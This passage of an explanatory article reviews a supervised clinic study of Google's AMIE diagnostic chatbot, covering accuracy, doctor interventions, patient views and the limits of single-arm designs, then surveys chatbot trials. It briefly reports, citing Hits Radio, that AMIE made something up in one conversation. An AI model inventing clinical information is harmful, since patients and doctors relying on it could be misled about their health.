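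Of the 114 people who began a chat, 100 completed it, and 98 of those went to their appointment. Of the 14 who did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the study's rules, five had system failures, and two had a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that the booking had not mentioned.

### Safety under supervision

A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk that someone would harm themselves or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

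Supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in 20. A clinic with 10,000 such chats a year could therefore have up to about 300 that needed stopping.

The March paper lists three occasions when supervisors stepped in with a comment. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as still to come. Reports on the *Lancet* version give higher counts. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that supervisors added clinical information in five conversations and that AMIE made something up in one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from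 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

The missing advice about emergency care matters more than the wrong date. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms need immediate attention may wait for the appointment even if their condition gets worse. In this study a doctor supplied the advice, but a patient using only a chatbot would not have had it.

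The study also didn't test how AMIE handles an emergency, because no participant needed to go to hospital straight away. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge or mislead the system.

### AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors'

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's diagnoses read the patient's record, including later tests and specialists' notes, and decided on the final diagnosis. Two doctors then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list and counted an exact or very close match as correct.

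| Position of the correct diagnosis | Patients, out of 98 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% |

AMIE may have influenced some of the final diagnoses it was judged against. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, which rested on the judgment of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list before the visit. Any such influence would make the doctor and AMIE agree more often, even when both were wrong. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients, though not significantly. It was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so this influence can't explain most of the result.

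AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation in both successful and unsuccessful cases, so it did not indicate whether the diagnosis was right. In the cases it diagnosed correctly, AMIE had often considered the right diagnosis from the patient's first message. Further questions did not usually help in the cases it got wrong.

Eight doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and care plans with those of the clinic's own doctors, and three of the eight judged each case. To hide the source, the team cut the two lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini to put the plans into a common format. The raters guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

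The clinic's doctors had one advantage in this comparison, because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Having less information was a reason to consider more diseases and suggest more tests, which may explain why AMIE's plans were less economical. As with Med-PaLM 2, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that AMIE and the doctors were equally good.

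### What patients and clinicians thought

Patients' attitudes to AI became more favourable after the chat and stayed that way after the appointment. In interviews, many praised AMIE's plain language and said the chat had helped them organize their thoughts. But fewer than half felt sure that the system would keep their information confidential, or thought it seemed honest and trustworthy. Patients also rated AMIE's empathy lower than the doctors who read the transcripts did.

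The clinic's doctors returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Of the other 44, they found AMIE helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. They rated one chat somewhat harmful. Hits Radio explains that AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

Doctors compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They felt they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more time checking them and discussing treatment. But some found it inefficient to read the transcript at a different time from their usual preparation. Supervisors worried that doctors might settle on AMIE's suggestions too early. They also noticed that older patients needed more time, because these patients typed slowly and often had long medication lists.

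### What a study without a control group can show

To measure the benefit of AMIE, researchers would need two figures:

effect of AMIE = average result with AMIE − average result without it

The Boston study provides only the first. Suppose the clinic's doctors correctly diagnosed 85 of the 98 patients after the chats. The results would look the same whether the doctors would have diagnosed 75 correctly without AMIE, in which case it helped ten patients, or 90, in which case it did harm.

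The same applies to the more favourable attitudes and better-prepared visits. Patients were paid, had a long conversation about their problem and spoke with a supervising doctor, any of which could have improved their experience. Google's announcement of the journal publication was titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but only a comparison with ordinary visits could establish that improvement.

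The study, which had only one group, showed that most patients who started a chat could finish it, that technical problems were common, and that doctors often lacked time to read the transcript. It also showed what kinds of mistakes AMIE made and how often its list of possible diagnoses included the final one. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit over normal care.

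The *Lancet* paper, as quoted by Hits Radio, concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in Britain, pointed out that a doctor had closely supervised every chat, so the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without that supervision. She called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care.

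### A model's accuracy and its user's accuracy

AMIE's 90% and the Oxford participants' score of about a third measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that AMIE is far better than the Oxford chatbots.

| | Oxford experiment | Boston clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | A participant, from a written scenario | A patient with real symptoms; the doctor adds an examination and the medical record |
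| Who asks the questions | Mostly the participant | AMIE, then the doctor |
| Who acts on the answer | The participant, alone | The patient and doctor together |
| What the researchers scored | The participant's final answer | AMIE's list of diagnoses |

In the Oxford study, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, which is the closest equivalent to AMIE's score. The comparison is rough because the patients and the scoring were different. Nobody in the Boston study asked patients after the chat what they thought they had or what they would have done without an appointment, so that study has no equivalent of the Oxford participants' score.

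Both kinds of accuracy matter for the 72-year-old woman with the headache, who might not think to mention her jaw pain. AMIE's questions might reveal it, and its list of possible diagnoses might then include giant cell arteritis. But she needs urgent referral, and in the Boston study an appointment could be five days after the chat. A correct list would help her only if she understood the danger or a doctor read the list in time.

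### Trials that measured patients' health

No randomized trial published in 2026 appears to have tested whether a conversational system for diagnosis improves patients' health. Such a trial could assign some patients to use the system before seeing a doctor and others to normal care, then compare missed diagnoses, delays in treatment and recovery. Studies of chatbots for other purposes come closer to testing effects on health, but their results are mixed.

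*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals. The chatbots used GPT-4o, a general model, with retrieval. One group had a chatbot that took account of each patient's clinical data, a second had a version that did not, and a third had standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than those with the non-personalized version, but did not differ significantly from those with standard care. The trial did not measure whether patients' health improved, and only 14 people in each group completed it.

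Mental health studies have measured symptoms directly. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports no benefit.

A trial by Heinz and colleagues had a better result. Adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder improved more with a chatbot than people on a waiting list did, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026). People on a waiting list receive no treatment, so some of that improvement may have come from having regular support of any kind. The chatbot also treated problems that researchers had already identified, so its success is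 not evidence that a chatbot can diagnose patients.
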